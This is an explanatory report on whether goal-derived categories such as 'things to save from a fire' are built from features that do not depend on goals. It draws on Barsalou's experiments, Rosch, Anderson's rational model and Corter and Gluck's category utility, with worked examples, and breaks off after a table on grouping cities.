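# Are goal-derived categories built from features that do not depend on the goal?

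## What are goal-derived categories, and what are they said to be built from?

A goal-derived category is a group of things that belong together because of something a person wants to do. The usual example is "things to save from a fire". Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common, and nobody would ordinarily group them together unless the house was burning. The entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the feature that unites them as "invaluable". By contrast, robins, pigeons and hawks share wings, feathers and beaks, and people group them as birds whether or not they have any plans involving birds.

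Categories like the one about the fire are common in everyday life. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) gave examples such as things to take on a camping trip, possible Halloween costumes and places to look for antique desks, and he remarked that psychologists had mostly studied common categories such as birds, furniture and fruit. The neglected categories raise a general question about learning: what does a learner build them from? The learner may already have the features, acquired for no particular purpose, and only need to combine them in a new way for a new goal. Or the features themselves may also depend on goals.

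### Categories, concepts and features

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) define a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, distinguish the category of dogs, which is all the dogs in the world, from the concept of dogs, which is whatever psychological state signifies thoughts of dogs. Two people can have different concepts of the same category, as when one recognises the poisonous mushrooms in a wood by colour and the other recognises the same mushrooms by smell.

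In this report, a feature is a property or dimension by which a learner distinguishes things, such as colour, smell, size, edibility or value. A learner's stock is all the features it has available. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, identify features by their role in cognition, such as making a new categorization possible, and add that people need not be aware of them. So a feature depends on the learner as much as on the thing. A dog can distinguish smells that its owner cannot, and Rosch noted in *Principles of Categorization* that the world as a dog perceives it must include attributes that no human perceives.

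Some combinations of features are more common than others. In examples from Rosch and her colleagues, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are, and objects that look like chairs are more likely to be good for sitting on than objects that look like cats. Psychologists call these patterns the correlational structure of the environment. Without them, ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 equally common kinds of object, and knowing nine of an object's features would not help in guessing the tenth. Taxonomic categories follow the correlational structure, in that their members share many correlated features. Anyone who hears that an animal is a bird can therefore guess that it has feathers and a beak and lays eggs.

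A goal-derived category cuts across groups of similar things. Barsalou's list of things to save from a burning house includes a dog and a stereo. The dog has far more in common with wolves and cows, which are not in the category, than with the stereo. Things to pack in a suitcase likewise include a shirt, a toothbrush and a book, which belong to the separate categories of clothing, toiletries and written materials.

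An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that someone has made up for a new goal and that is not yet established in memory. "Things to sell at a garage sale" is ad hoc for someone holding a first garage sale but may be familiar by the fifth, though its members are just as miscellaneous. Barsalou later introduced "goal-derived" to cover both new and familiar cases, but in his 2021 chapter, *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*, he uses it only for well-established ones. The wider sense is more useful for asking what the categories consist of, since practice alone does not change which things belong to them.

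Some goal-derived categories are so familiar that they no longer seem goal-derived. The best example is food. The word seems to name a kind of thing, as "bird" does, but it covers apples, salmon and bread, which are grouped together because people can eat them and get some nourishment and pleasure from them. Many plants and animals closely related to the edible ones are not food. When Rosch and her colleagues chose taxonomies for their experiments, they excluded any general term that cut across a large number of other taxonomies, and gave food as their example. The Open Encyclopedia's entry gives "buyer", "seller" and "payment" as further examples of goal-derived categories. Such categories therefore extend beyond special situations like house fires and camping trips, and a theory of concepts that excluded them would miss a good part of the ordinary vocabulary.

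### The puzzle, and the building-block reply

If people form concepts to suit their goals, learners with different goals might have few concepts in common. In the same living room, a removal man sorts the contents into things one person can carry and things that need two, while a burglar looks for things worth taking. Neither has much use for the other's categories, and it is not obvious how much of what they see in the room is the same.

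The building-block claim is an answer to this. Both men know roughly what each object weighs, how bulky it is and what it would sell for. The removal man's category is "heavy or bulky", the burglar's is "valuable and light", and the two differ only in how they combine these shared features. Barsalou similarly suggested that people can make new concepts by combining properties in memory with "and" and "or", as in "flammable and near a heat source". The claim is attractive because it explains how learners can understand one another even though goals can vary without limit. On this account, the variety comes from recombining a common stock of features.

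It is really three claims, though, and they can fail separately.

The expressibility claim is that every goal-derived category can be defined using a common set of features. If the features are f₁ to fₙ, any object x has a list of values, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), and a category is a rule, such as "valuable and light", that takes this list and returns "in" or "out". Only the rule changes from goal to goal. It would count against the claim if two objects had the same value on every feature in the set but only one belonged to the category. For example, two gold rings may have the same weight, design and price, but only the one that was a grandmother's belongs in the category of things to save from a fire.

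A defender of the claim can add "family history" to the stock of features, and the rings are then no longer a counterexample. That is fair once, but if it is always allowed, nothing could ever count against expressibility, because any feature a new category needs can be added. The stock therefore has to be fixed before we consider the categories. According to Schyns and his colleagues, a fixed stock faces a dilemma. Fairly high-level features are useful for categorizing as they stand but not flexible enough to describe every object that might matter for some new task, while tiny fragments, such as the pixels of an image, are far more flexible but fail to capture the regularities that the categories depend on. "Fragile" may well be a function of pixels in some sense, but that function would be extremely complicated and no help to someone packing a vase. Expressibility is therefore interesting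 only when the stock is limited and the rules over it are reasonably simple.

The sharing claim is that actual learners with different goals learn the same stock of features. In the living room example, the removal man would have the burglar's sense of what is valuable, although he is paid the same for carrying a print as for carrying an original. Testing this requires finding out what he can tell apart, which may be more than he mentions. If he never talks about prices but can rank the pictures sensibly by price when asked, he has the feature and ignores it. If he cannot tell a print from an original after years of carrying both, and the burglar can after looking at the same pictures for just as long, that is evidence against sharing. Both need to have looked at the same pictures, since otherwise the difference might come from what they had seen rather than from their goals.

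The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a more cautious version of the sharing claim, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes despite very different ancestors, and the essay proposes that different cognitive systems likewise reach the same abstractions when they face similar selection pressures and learn in similar environments. This convergence could be robust in practice and still break down when the learner's architecture or the pressure on it changes. A goal is presumably one source of pressure, so this version implies less agreement as goals diverge.

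According to the prediction claim, learners share a stock of features because the stock is determined by its use in predicting the world, independent of any particular goal. For example, the weight of a box affects whether the shelf under it will sag, whether a draught could move it and how much it would hurt if it landed on someone's foot. Anyone who wants to anticipate what happens in a room therefore has a reason to learn about weight, whatever else they want. It would count against the claim if learners missed a highly predictive feature until some goal required it, or if they shared a feature that predicted almost nothing.

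The agreement between the removal man and the burglar may be good evidence that they share features, but it is weak evidence for the prediction claim. They have the same kind of body, probably speak the same language, and have many goals in common besides their jobs, such as avoiding injury. Any of these could explain why they share features. Good prediction also doesn't require everyone to use the same features. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper, starts with two agents who make the same predictions about what they both observe but use completely different hidden variables. It then examines when one agent's variable must still be a function of the other's.

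### The rival view

Everyone agrees that goals affect which features a person attends to. In its strongest form, the rival view holds that goals also determine which features exist for a learner at all. If so, two people with different purposes may lack the shared features on which the building-block reply depends.

Schyns and his colleagues give the most direct argument that the need to categorize can lead people to create new features. They want to keep the advantages of describing many objects with few elements, but they object to a fixed set of elements. A learner with a fixed set can never learn a category that requires a feature neither in that set nor derivable from it. Since it is unrealistic to expect any creature to start with everything it might need, they conclude that people must be able to create features, and that the need to categorize is one of the things that makes them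 do so. The argument depends on how broadly one reads "derivable". If the starting set is rich enough and can be combined freely enough, a feature that looks new might be a combination of old ones that has become quick and automatic.

When Rosch began her work on the structure of everyday categories, she thought of attributes as inherent in the real world. She began to doubt this when she looked at the attributes that people in her experiments had listed. "Seat", as an attribute of a chair, seems to mean nothing until one knows that the object is a chair. A piano is "large" for a piece of furniture but not compared with a building. "You eat on it", said of a table, presupposes a good deal about human beings and their meals. She came to suspect that people can analyse objects into attributes like these only after they have the category system. She also wrote that which attributes people perceive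 depends on many things to do with "the functional needs of the knower". She still held that attributes are correlated in the perceived world, where wings occur with feathers, however people came to treat wings as a separate part. But her doubts undermine the idea that the features come before the categories.

The same doubt applies to the fire example. An heirloom is invaluable only to people who care about it, so being invaluable does not seem to be a property of the heirloom in the way that its weight is. A defender of building blocks can answer that the family valued the heirloom long before the fire, and that they use the same feature when they insure it, lock it away or argue over a will. That seems right, but it shows only that the feature does not depend on the goal of the moment. It may still depend on what the family wants from life in general. The phrase "does not depend on the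 goal" can mean independence from the immediate goal alone or from these general concerns as well. Quick improvisation during a fire requires only features that were there beforehand, whereas the prediction claim requires features that a learner with quite different concerns would also have acquired.

Some researchers hold that every concept is ad hoc, even "bird". Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that the stability of concepts may be an illusion and that people construct them afresh at each use. *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, an article for the Psychonomic Society, likewise describes all categorization as starting with a category tailored to the functional requirements of the situation. An earlier version of the idea comes from Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no defining conditions in common. According to the Open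 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization, his point was that people impose a definition suited to their goals when they use the word "game".

These proposals sound like strong versions of the rival view, but they do not establish it. People could represent a category differently each time while drawing on the same features, so evidence of variation is not yet evidence that the features themselves change. The entry on ad hoc categories makes a related distinction, between categories that cut across correlational structure to serve a goal and the endless variation in how people represent any category from one occasion to the next.

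### The same question in a neural network

Much of the relevant evidence comes from artificial neural networks, because it is fairly easy to vary a network's goal while holding everything else constant, which is hard to do with people. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, puts it through a series of simple calculations, and produces an output, such as "edible" or "not edible". Researchers give the network a task, which serves as its goal, by choosing a measure of error for its outputs. The network learns the task by adjusting its parameters until the error is low.

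The adjustment relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, computes the gradient again on new examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. Its features form because they help to reduce the error, or as by-products of training.

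A network's representation of an input is its internal activity between input and output, a long list of numbers that differs from one photograph to another. The last step, called the readout or head, turns the representation into an answer for a particular task. Several readouts can use the same representation, with one reporting whether the object in the picture is edible and another whether it is heavy. The network counterpart of the building-block claim is that the features are in the representation and the goal is in the readout. If the sharing claim held for networks, one could train a network on edibility, freeze everything except the last step, and fit a simple new readout that judges weight about as well as a network trained on weight from the start. If the new readout did badly, the first network would have either failed to learn or discarded information needed to judge weight.

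One can also train a single network on both tasks at once. Each task then has its own gradient for the shared parameters, and the two gradients may point in different directions.

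## How do people put together a category to serve a goal?

People often need a category they have never used before. Someone planning a first holiday by rail has no list in memory of places that are easy to reach by train, and nobody will teach them one by pointing out examples. Barsalou described how people might build such a category in a 1991 chapter, *Deriving categories to achieve goals*, and restated the account thirty years later in *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*. In his account, people make new categories by combining things they already know, which is close to the building-block claim.

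### From a goal to a category

People start with a frame, which is their knowledge of a kind of activity, organized as a set of attributes to fill in. The frame for a trip has attributes for the location, the transport and the things to pack. Deciding to take a holiday activates the frame, and the person then refines each attribute by adding constraints, which rule out some values, and optimizations, which rank the rest.

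In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a traveller who lives in Glasgow wants a location that trains go to (a constraint), with as few stops as possible (an optimization). These requirements refine the attribute "location", which then works as a concept. The places that fit the concept are the category, perhaps Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. The traveller picks one of them and repeats the process for the other attributes.

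Some invented figures make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the traveller is considering six cities and knows three features of each.

| City | Hours by train | Price of a room | Summer temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverness | 3.5 | £90 | 18°C |
| York | 4 | £100 | 21°C |
| London | 5 | £150 | 23°C |
| Brussels | 9 | £110 | 23°C |
| Paris | 9 | £140 | 25°C |
| Barcelona | 18 | £120 | 28°C |

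The first goal is a weekend away. The constraint is a journey of at most five hours, which leaves Inverness, York and London as options. The optimization is to minimize the price of the room, which ranks Inverness first, York second and London last.

Now suppose the goal is two weeks of warm weather on a small budget. The constraint is that a room costs £120 or less, and the optimization is to be as warm as possible. The category becomes Barcelona, Brussels, York and Inverness, in that order. London has dropped out, Barcelona has come in at the top, and Inverness has gone from the best example to the worst. The table is the same as before. The building-block claim is true in this small case, because the categories for both goals are built from the same features using different rules.

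The constraint determines which cities belong to the category, while the optimization determines how good an example each one is. The ideal is the target value of an optimization. For the weekend away, it would be a free room, which none of the six cities offers. Members of a category often lack the ideal value. According to the Open Encyclopedia's entry, the ideal for foods to eat on a diet is zero calories, although few of those foods have it.

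A third goal is to find a city where the traveller's child, who has a severe peanut allergy, can eat out safely. The traveller cannot identify such cities from any combination of hours, prices and temperatures, and has to find out something new about each one. Another parent, who has managed the same allergy for years, may already think of places in terms of how safely a child with the allergy could eat there. Both parents could follow Barsalou's procedure perfectly, but only the second could build the category from what they already know.

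The attributes of a frame also affect one another, so their values must be coordinated. Once the traveller has chosen Barcelona, for example, a heavy coat no longer belongs among the things to pack. Barsalou describes goal-derived categories as supplying coordinated patterns of values for a frame.

In his 1983 paper, Barsalou described simpler ways of making a new concept. One is to add a property to a familiar concept or remove one, as when someone furnishing an office looks for a desk with a large surface, or a dieter orders a salad without dressing. He also suggested that people find members of a new category by going through familiar categories and checking whether each member fits the new concept. To think of restaurants to watch a sunset in, they might go through the local Indian restaurants, then the seafood restaurants, and check each for large windows, a western exposure and an unobstructed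 view.

Barsalou acknowledged that this account doesn't explain how a person with a goal knows which properties are relevant to it. He thought this was perhaps one of the most difficult problems about ad hoc categories, and expected a theory of problem solving to provide the solution. Frames help, since the frame for a trip already includes the attributes that usually matter on trips. But they don't explain why a traveller who wants sunshine thinks of temperature and never considers the number of letters in the city's name.

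### How weakly ad hoc categories are held in memory

If people make up ad hoc categories as they need them, there should be little trace of those categories in memory beforehand. Barsalou's 1983 experiments tested this in several ways.

In one experiment, twenty students named the first four members that came to mind for each of nine common categories, such as fruit, and nine ad hoc ones, such as ways to make friends. The eighty answers for each common category included about 20 different things on average, compared with 37 for each ad hoc category. Evidently the students had ready-made answers for the common categories but had to search for members of the ad hoc ones. Another group, given fifteen seconds per category, wrote down an average of 5.67 members of each common category and 4.22 of each ad hoc one.

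Another experiment tested recall. Three groups of twelve students each saw 48 words in twelve sets of four. One group's sets came from common categories, another's came from ad hoc categories, and the third's contained unrelated words. The first two groups saw the category's name before each set, and the third saw a row of Xs. Barsalou counted a category as accessed if a student remembered at least one of its four words.

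| Type of set | Categories accessed (of 12) | Words recalled per accessed category (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 9.42 | 2.94 |
| Ad hoc | 7.33 | 2.72 |
| Unrelated words | 7.33 | 2.15 |

A name such as "plunder taken by conquerors" was therefore no better than a row of Xs at helping students get back to a set of words. Once they had got back to the set, though, the ad hoc category helped them recall the remaining words. So people can use an ad hoc category to organise what they learn, even if they can't easily retrieve the category later.

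In the last experiment, students instead saw four items and had to say what category they belonged to. One set was "get involved in local politics", "get rich", "have a garage sale" and "go to school". Half the students first read a short story about the goal, which for this set described a man called Martin who had moved to the west coast and had no friends there. Twelve students' labels for an ad hoc set expressed nearly six different ideas on average without the stories, and slightly more than two with them. The stories made the task no easier for fruit, birds and sports. Barsalou thought it was a good thing that ad hoc categories stay out of mind until someone needs them, because thinking of emergency firewood at the sight of every chair would be very distracting.

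These results fit the idea of composition, because people have to build a category that is not in memory from something that is. They are weaker evidence about goals, since several of the ad hoc categories, including "things that have a smell" and "things that can float", served no particular goal. Barsalou attributed the differences to how often people had used the categories before. He also reported unpublished work with Brian Ross in which people practised with ad hoc categories for a week. Afterwards, they could estimate how many members of each had appeared in a list as well as they could for common categories.

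### What makes something a good example

People agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists call this difference typicality and usually explain it by central tendency, meaning that a robin is, on average, more like other birds than a penguin is. Barsalou's students agreed about typicality as much in ad hoc categories, which people make up on the spot, as in common ones. The average correlation between two students' ratings was .56 for the ad hoc categories and .50 for the common ones. The members of an ad hoc category such as things to save from a fire hardly resemble one another, so this agreement needs an explanation other than central tendency.

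Barsalou compared three explanations in his 1985 paper, *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure in categories*. His first experiment used nine taxonomic and nine goal-derived categories. People rated how good an example each member was of its category, and Barsalou examined which of three other measures predicted those ratings.

To measure central tendency, he had people judge how similar pairs of members were, and averaged the judgements for each member. To measure ideals, he chose a dimension related to a goal that the category might serve, and had people rate every member on it. For foods not to eat on a diet, the obvious dimension is calories. For the last measure, frequency of instantiation, people estimated how often a thing turns up as a member of the category. This is different from general familiarity, since people are familiar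 with bricks, for example, but rarely receive them as birthday presents.

The three measures overlap, so Barsalou used partial correlations, which show how closely one measure correlates with typicality when the other two are held constant. A partial correlation of 0 means the measure adds nothing to the other two, and 1 means it accounts perfectly for what they leave unexplained.

| Predictor of typicality | Goal-derived categories | Taxonomic categories |
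|---|---|---|
| Central tendency | .05 | .71 |
| Ideals | .44 | .45 |
| Frequency of instantiation | .51 | .36 |

The top row shows the most striking difference. People judge a bird or a piece of furniture to be a much better example of its category if it resembles the other members, but resemblance gives no such advantage in goal-derived categories. We would expect this if people judge members of goal-derived categories by a few features that matter to the goal and ignore the rest.

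The ideals row fits less neatly with a division between the two kinds of category, because ideals mattered just as much, on average, in the taxonomic categories as in the goal-derived ones. So people seem to judge even ordinary kinds of thing partly by how well they serve some purpose. This did not hold for every category. For vegetables, the ideal Barsalou tested in 1985 was how much people like them, and it had almost no relation to typicality (−.02). The Open Encyclopedia's entry uses vegetables to illustrate the role of ideals, but it gives their ideal as being maximally nutritious.

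His explanation of how goals affect typicality, already present in the 1983 paper, is that the same process of comparison is at work in every category, while the goal changes what goes into it. In a simplified form, the typicality of a thing x for a goal g is

T(x, g) = w₁(g)·s₁(x, g) + … + wₙ(g)·sₙ(x, g)

where sᵢ measures how well x matches the value that the goal calls for on feature i, and wᵢ is the weight that the goal gives to that feature. For foods not to eat on a diet, calories get nearly all the weight and colour gets none, which makes butter an excellent example and celery a terrible one. For birds, the weight is spread over many correlated features. The goal sets the weights and the desired values, but the list of features from 1 to n stays the same. This is the building-block claim in the form of an equation, and the typicality ratings are compatible with it. They do not test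 whether the list really stays the same.

Correlations also cannot show whether ideals cause typicality or merely accompany it. Barsalou's second experiment addressed this by changing the context in which people learned about two groups of fictional individuals. Some participants believed that the groups were physical education teachers and current events teachers, while others read the same descriptions but believed that the groups were programmers who used different computer languages. The teacher labels make certain habits relevant, since people expect a physical education teacher to exercise. Typicality depended on ideals when participants had the teacher labels, and on central tendency when they had the programmer labels, which did not make any particular habits relevant.

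The descriptions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how people thought of the groups. This is good evidence that the weights can change. But Barsalou supplied the features himself in the descriptions, so the experiment could not show whether a goal would lead people to notice a feature they would otherwise miss.

Typicality does not always change so readily with a person's goals. In a review, *Typicality*, Dieciuc and Folstein (2018) cite an experiment by Kim and Murphy in which adopting different points of view changed people's judgements of ideals but not their judgements of typicality. Dieciuc and Folstein propose two kinds of typicality. Structural typicality reflects the correlations among features that a person has stored over the years, and functional typicality reflects how well a thing fits the task at hand. For example, a tree is normally more like a bush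 than like a car, but not to someone who needs a heavy object to tie a rope to.

### Where the parts come from

People can only build a category from features that already exist. The traveller, for example, must know about prices before sorting cities by price. But a feature can exist before the current goal and still depend on what people want in general, as with the family heirloom.

Most people who know the calories in a slice of toast, for example, learned them because they, or the people around them, wanted to control their weight. A defender of the prediction claim could answer that the energy in food is worth knowing for other reasons, such as predicting how far someone can walk before they need to eat again. That may be true, but the experiments on typicality cannot settle the question, because every participant had pursued goals all their life before taking part.

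In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), Barsalou proposed that the parts come from selective attention, which picks out components of experience, such as green or hot. On his account, people store these components in memory and combine them later. This explains how someone can have a feature ready before a new goal arises. But the features still aren't independent of goals in general, because what people attend to depends partly on what they are trying to do. For example, a cook and a plumber may notice different things in the same kitchen.

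Features may also change meaning when people combine them. Medin and Shoben argued in 1988 that understanding a phrase such as "friendly computer" takes more than joining the attributes of the two words. A friendly computer is easy to use, which is not what makes a person friendly. If many features shift like this, people putting together a category such as "friendly places to stay" have to work out what makes a hotel friendly, rather than just select places already labelled "friendly". The features they use, such as helpful staff, might still be independent of the goal, but the rule for combining them would be more complicated than "and" and "or".

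The finding that ideals shape taxonomic categories bears on the question but does not settle it. If people search familiar categories for members of new ones, as in the restaurant example, and goals have already influenced those familiar categories, then the material for the new categories is not entirely free of goals. Ideals also differ between groups of people, even for natural kinds such as trees. But an ideal affects which birds or trees count as the best examples. Two people could weight features differently in every category, according to their goals, and still share all the same features.

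### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Casasanto and Lupyan would apply the term "ad hoc" far more widely, because they suggest that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it. They propose that the details of a concept come from the interaction between retrieval cues and the physical, social and linguistic context. If they are right, every word has indefinitely many meanings, communication only ever has to be good enough, and nobody has exactly the same idea twice.

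Some of Barsalou's own results point in this direction. When his students labelled sets of fruit or birds after reading a story, they agreed slightly less than students who had read no story, because they wrote labels like "John's favorite fruit" where the others just wrote "fruit". They had adapted a familiar category to the situation. His 1983 paper also gives the example of a basketball: "round" might come to mind whenever someone thinks of one, but "floats" only when there is water nearby. Casasanto and Lupyan disagree with him about "round", because they think everything in a concept depends on context.

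In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Barsalou replies by distinguishing this variation from the way some categories cut across correlational structure to serve goals. He had proposed the variation himself in the 1980s, under names such as "context dependence" and "concept instability", and it occurs in taxonomic categories too. For example, "bird" follows the correlational structure of the world, but a person may think of very different things when a bird is trapped in the attic and when one is on the dinner table.

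The wider use of the term has spread to research on how language affects thought. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, introduce a set of studies in which the effects of language on thinking varied in degree and depended on factors such as task demands and memory load. They describe concepts as "dynamically assembled in response to situational demands" and present this as a challenge to the idea of a fixed conceptual structure based on features. Like other evidence of variation, these findings are stronger evidence against fixed concepts than against fixed features. Even Casasanto and Lupyan's cues for retrieval suggest that something is already stored in memory.

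Evidence from brain disease suggests that at least some of this material is long-lasting. Dieciuc and Folstein describe patients with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Asked to draw animals from memory, such patients have drawn a camel without its hump and a duck with four legs. They lose what is distinctive about an animal and fill in what is common among animals, and they make similar errors when they name or sort things. Such a consistent pattern is hard to explain unless these tasks draw on the same store of knowledge, and that store reflects which features usually go together.

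In a comment beneath the Psychonomic Society article on ad hoc concepts, Barsalou wrote that the brain's stability impressed him as much as its flexibility, and mentioned how hard it is to change people's habits. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote the article, replied that most experiments are designed to limit variation, and so create the stability they seem to find. Her warning is fair for laboratory studies of typicality, in which everyone rates the same list of words in the same quiet room, but it applies less to the four-legged duck, which no experimenter designed.

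## Do categories exist to predict features, and do goal-derived ones fit that account?

Several theories of concepts hold that categories exist to predict features. People notice a few features of a thing, decide what kind of thing it is, and expect the rest. The patient who drew a duck with four legs made a reasonable guess of this kind, since most animals people draw have four. If categories exist for prediction, that would explain why English has a word for birds but none for things that are either blue or heavier than a bicycle.

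It is harder to see why anyone would want a category of things to save from a fire. Someone who puts an object in that category already knows that it is precious and light enough to carry, and can't predict much else about it from its membership. So either goal-derived categories exist for some reason other than predicting features, or the prediction theory has to include goals.

### Anderson's model

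John Anderson studied categories by rational analysis, which starts from the problem the mind has to solve rather than the mechanism that solves it. According to MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, this method needs assumptions about what people maximize, how their environment is structured and what limits they work under. The researcher works out the best solution and expects people to behave in much the same way, because evolution has adapted them to the problem. Similarly, someone who had never seen a fish could predict a good deal about its shape from the physics of water.

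In his 1991 model, Anderson assumed that people try to predict features as accurately as possible. He also assumed that things fall into separate categories, and that features are independent of one another within each category. For example, once you know that an animal is a fox, knowing that it has a bushy tail doesn't help you predict whether it is timid. Finally, he assumed that people can consider only one way of dividing things up at a time, which they revise with each new thing they meet.

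When something new turns up, the model starts with a prior, which is the probability of each category before anyone has looked at the thing's features. If n things have turned up so far and nₖ of them are in category k, the prior probability of that category is

P(k) = c·nₖ / (1 − c + c·n)

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily things go together. The remaining probability, (1 − c) / (1 − c + c·n), goes to the possibility that the thing belongs to a new category.

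Suppose a visitor to a village has met six cats and three foxes, and c is 0.5. The next animal is a cat with probability 0.6, a fox with probability 0.3 and an animal from a new category with probability 0.1. The prior gives larger categories a higher probability, and the probability of a new category falls as the visitor sees more animals.

The visitor now glimpses a bushy tail in the hedge. Suppose the probability of a bushy tail is .2 for a cat, .8 for a fox and .4 for an unfamiliar kind of animal. Multiplying each probability by the category's prior gives .12, .24 and .04. Dividing these by their total, .4, gives probabilities of .3 for a cat, .6 for a fox and .1 for an unfamiliar kind of animal.

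The visitor would like to know whether the animal will run away. The model averages over all the possible categories:

P(feature | observed) = Σₖ P(k | observed) · P(feature | k)

If cats run away with probability .4, foxes with probability .9 and unfamiliar animals with probability .5, the answer is (.3 × .4) + (.6 × .9) + (.1 × .5) = .71.

In this model, the name of a category is one more feature to predict. The visitor predicts whether the villagers would call the animal a fox in the same way as they predict whether it will run. The model's own categories therefore don't have to match the ones that have names.

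This suggests that the model could include goal-derived categories by treating "would be saved from a fire" as another feature to predict from an object's category. That would work well enough for photograph albums, which nearly everyone would save, and bricks, which nobody would, but it fails for two gold rings that differ only in that one was a grandmother's. The model treats features as independent within a category, so if both rings are classed simply as rings, it gives them the same chance of being saved. To tell them apart, it would need a separate category for heirlooms, but the prior favours large categories, and an heirloom ring differs little from other rings except in its history. The model therefore has trouble when a goal depends on a feature that doesn't correlate with many others.

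### Category utility

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, wanted to know why most people call a thing a chair rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. Psychologists call this preferred middle level the basic level, and it is hard to define statistically. Choosing the category that is most probable given a feature favours the most general one, because a thing with wings is always at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Choosing the category that makes a feature most probable favours the most specific one, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

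Corter and Gluck instead asked how much a category improves guesses about features. Suppose 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, and someone has to guess whether an unseen newspaper does. People tend to match the probabilities in such tasks, so they guess "picture" about 60% of the time. The chance that they guess "picture" and are right is .6 × .6 = .36. If they learn that the newspaper is a tabloid, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, the chance rises to .9 × .9 = .81, an improvement of .45. A third of all newspapers in the example are tabloids, so the category's average contribution is .45 / 3 = .15. All newspapers use black ink, so knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid does not help predict its ink.

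Adding this up over all the features gives the category utility of c:

CU(c) = P(c) · Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

A category scores well on the measure if it is common and its members have features that other things tend to lack. Corter and Gluck tested the measure on feature lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments.

| Hierarchy | Specific level (e.g. cling peach) | Basic level (e.g. peach) | General level (e.g. fruit) |
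|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Furniture | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Musical instruments | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0 |

The basic level scored highest for all nine basic categories, but the zeros in the last column were unavoidable because Corter and Gluck had compared each fruit only with other fruit, so learning that something was a fruit could not help. When they added an invented contrasting category, only five of the nine basic categories still scored highest. In another test, which used made-up tools from an experiment by Murphy and Smith, the middle level scored .47, against .30 for the specific level and .31 for the general one. People had also recognised the tools fastest at the middle level.

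Corter and Gluck counted all the features because an animal's needs and goals vary over time, so it benefits from accurate information about virtually everything. When looking for food, for example, it needs to know whether a plant is poisonous, nutritious, sweet or tough. Their reasoning is close to the prediction claim. Goals are the reason for wanting to predict anything, but there are so many that no single one determines which features are worth knowing.

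### When a goal-derived category wins

A hypothetical world contains only four birds and four tools. The birds all have wings, feathers and a beak, and the tools have none of these. Two of the birds and two of the tools are valuable.

| Feature | Share of all eight things | Share of birds | Share of valuable things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| Feathers | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| Beak | .5 | 1 | .5 |
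| Valuable | .5 | .5 | 1 |

Knowing that something is a bird improves guesses about wings, feathers and beak by 1² − .5² = .75 each, but doesn't improve guesses about value. Half the things are birds, so the category utility of "birds" is .5 × (.75 + .75 + .75) = 1.125. Knowing that something is valuable improves only guesses about value, so the category utility of "valuable things" is .5 × .75 = .375. These figures count only the presence of features. Counting absences too gives .75 and .25, the same three-to-one ratio.

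The unweighted measure therefore gives "birds" a higher score than "valuable things" even when the house is burning. Corter and Gluck acknowledged that their measure treats all features as equally important, and said weights would be straightforward to add. If value has weight w and the other features have a weight of 1, "valuable things" scores .375w and "birds" still scores 1.125, so the goal-derived category scores higher when w exceeds 3.

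The threshold is 3 in this example because three features go along with being a bird. If the birds shared thirty such features, w would have to exceed 30. The threshold also depends on how finely someone divides the features. Replacing "beak" with "upper beak" and "lower beak" would raise it to 4 without changing the birds. In a fire, beaks, wings and feathers don't matter. If their weights drop to zero, "valuable things" wins with any weight above zero.

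Adding the weights is easy, but it changes what the theory explains. The original measure needs only a list of features and how common each one is, and it gives the same result for everyone. With weights, the best categories differ from person to person, so prediction alone no longer determines which categories people should have. And if a theorist can choose the weights after seeing the category, the theory can explain almost any category, including things that are blue or heavier than a bicycle. The weights therefore need independent evidence. For example, a researcher could ask people what would matter to them in a fire before asking them to sort any objects.

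The building-block claim still holds fairly well after the change. Both scores come from the same four features, and the goal affects only how much each one counts, as in Barsalou's account of typicality.

Weights also help to explain why many goal-derived categories are not stored in memory. Suppose a person has four equally common kinds of goal, each depending on a different one of the four features. When value matters, "valuable things" scores .375 and "birds" scores 0. Averaged over all occasions, though, "birds" scores .28 and "valuable things" .09. This person would do well to store the category of birds permanently and put together the category of valuable things when needed, which is roughly what Barsalou's students seemed to do with common and ad hoc categories. But if more than half of the occasions concerned value, as they might for an insurance assessor, "valuable things" would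 have the higher average and be worth storing.

The same reasoning limits the sharing claim. A learner has no reason to acquire a feature that has no weight in any of its goals and doesn't help to predict anything that does. Corter and Gluck's argument that nearly everything is worth knowing applies better to a creature with varied needs than to one that does a single job all its life.

### Do values only choose the questions?

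One way to reconcile goals with prediction is to say that a person's values determine what they want to predict and how much each kind of error matters to them. Given those values, the facts determine which categories are good, regardless of what the person wishes.

Suppose a traveller divides the six cities from the holiday example into two groups, then has to guess a city's temperature or price knowing only its group. The best guess is the group's average. The table gives the average squared error of these guesses, so lower numbers are better.

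| Grouping | Error for temperature | Error for price of a room |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 9.7 | 447 |
| Britain / the Continent | 4.2 | 422 |
| Capitals / other cities | 9.2 | 222 |
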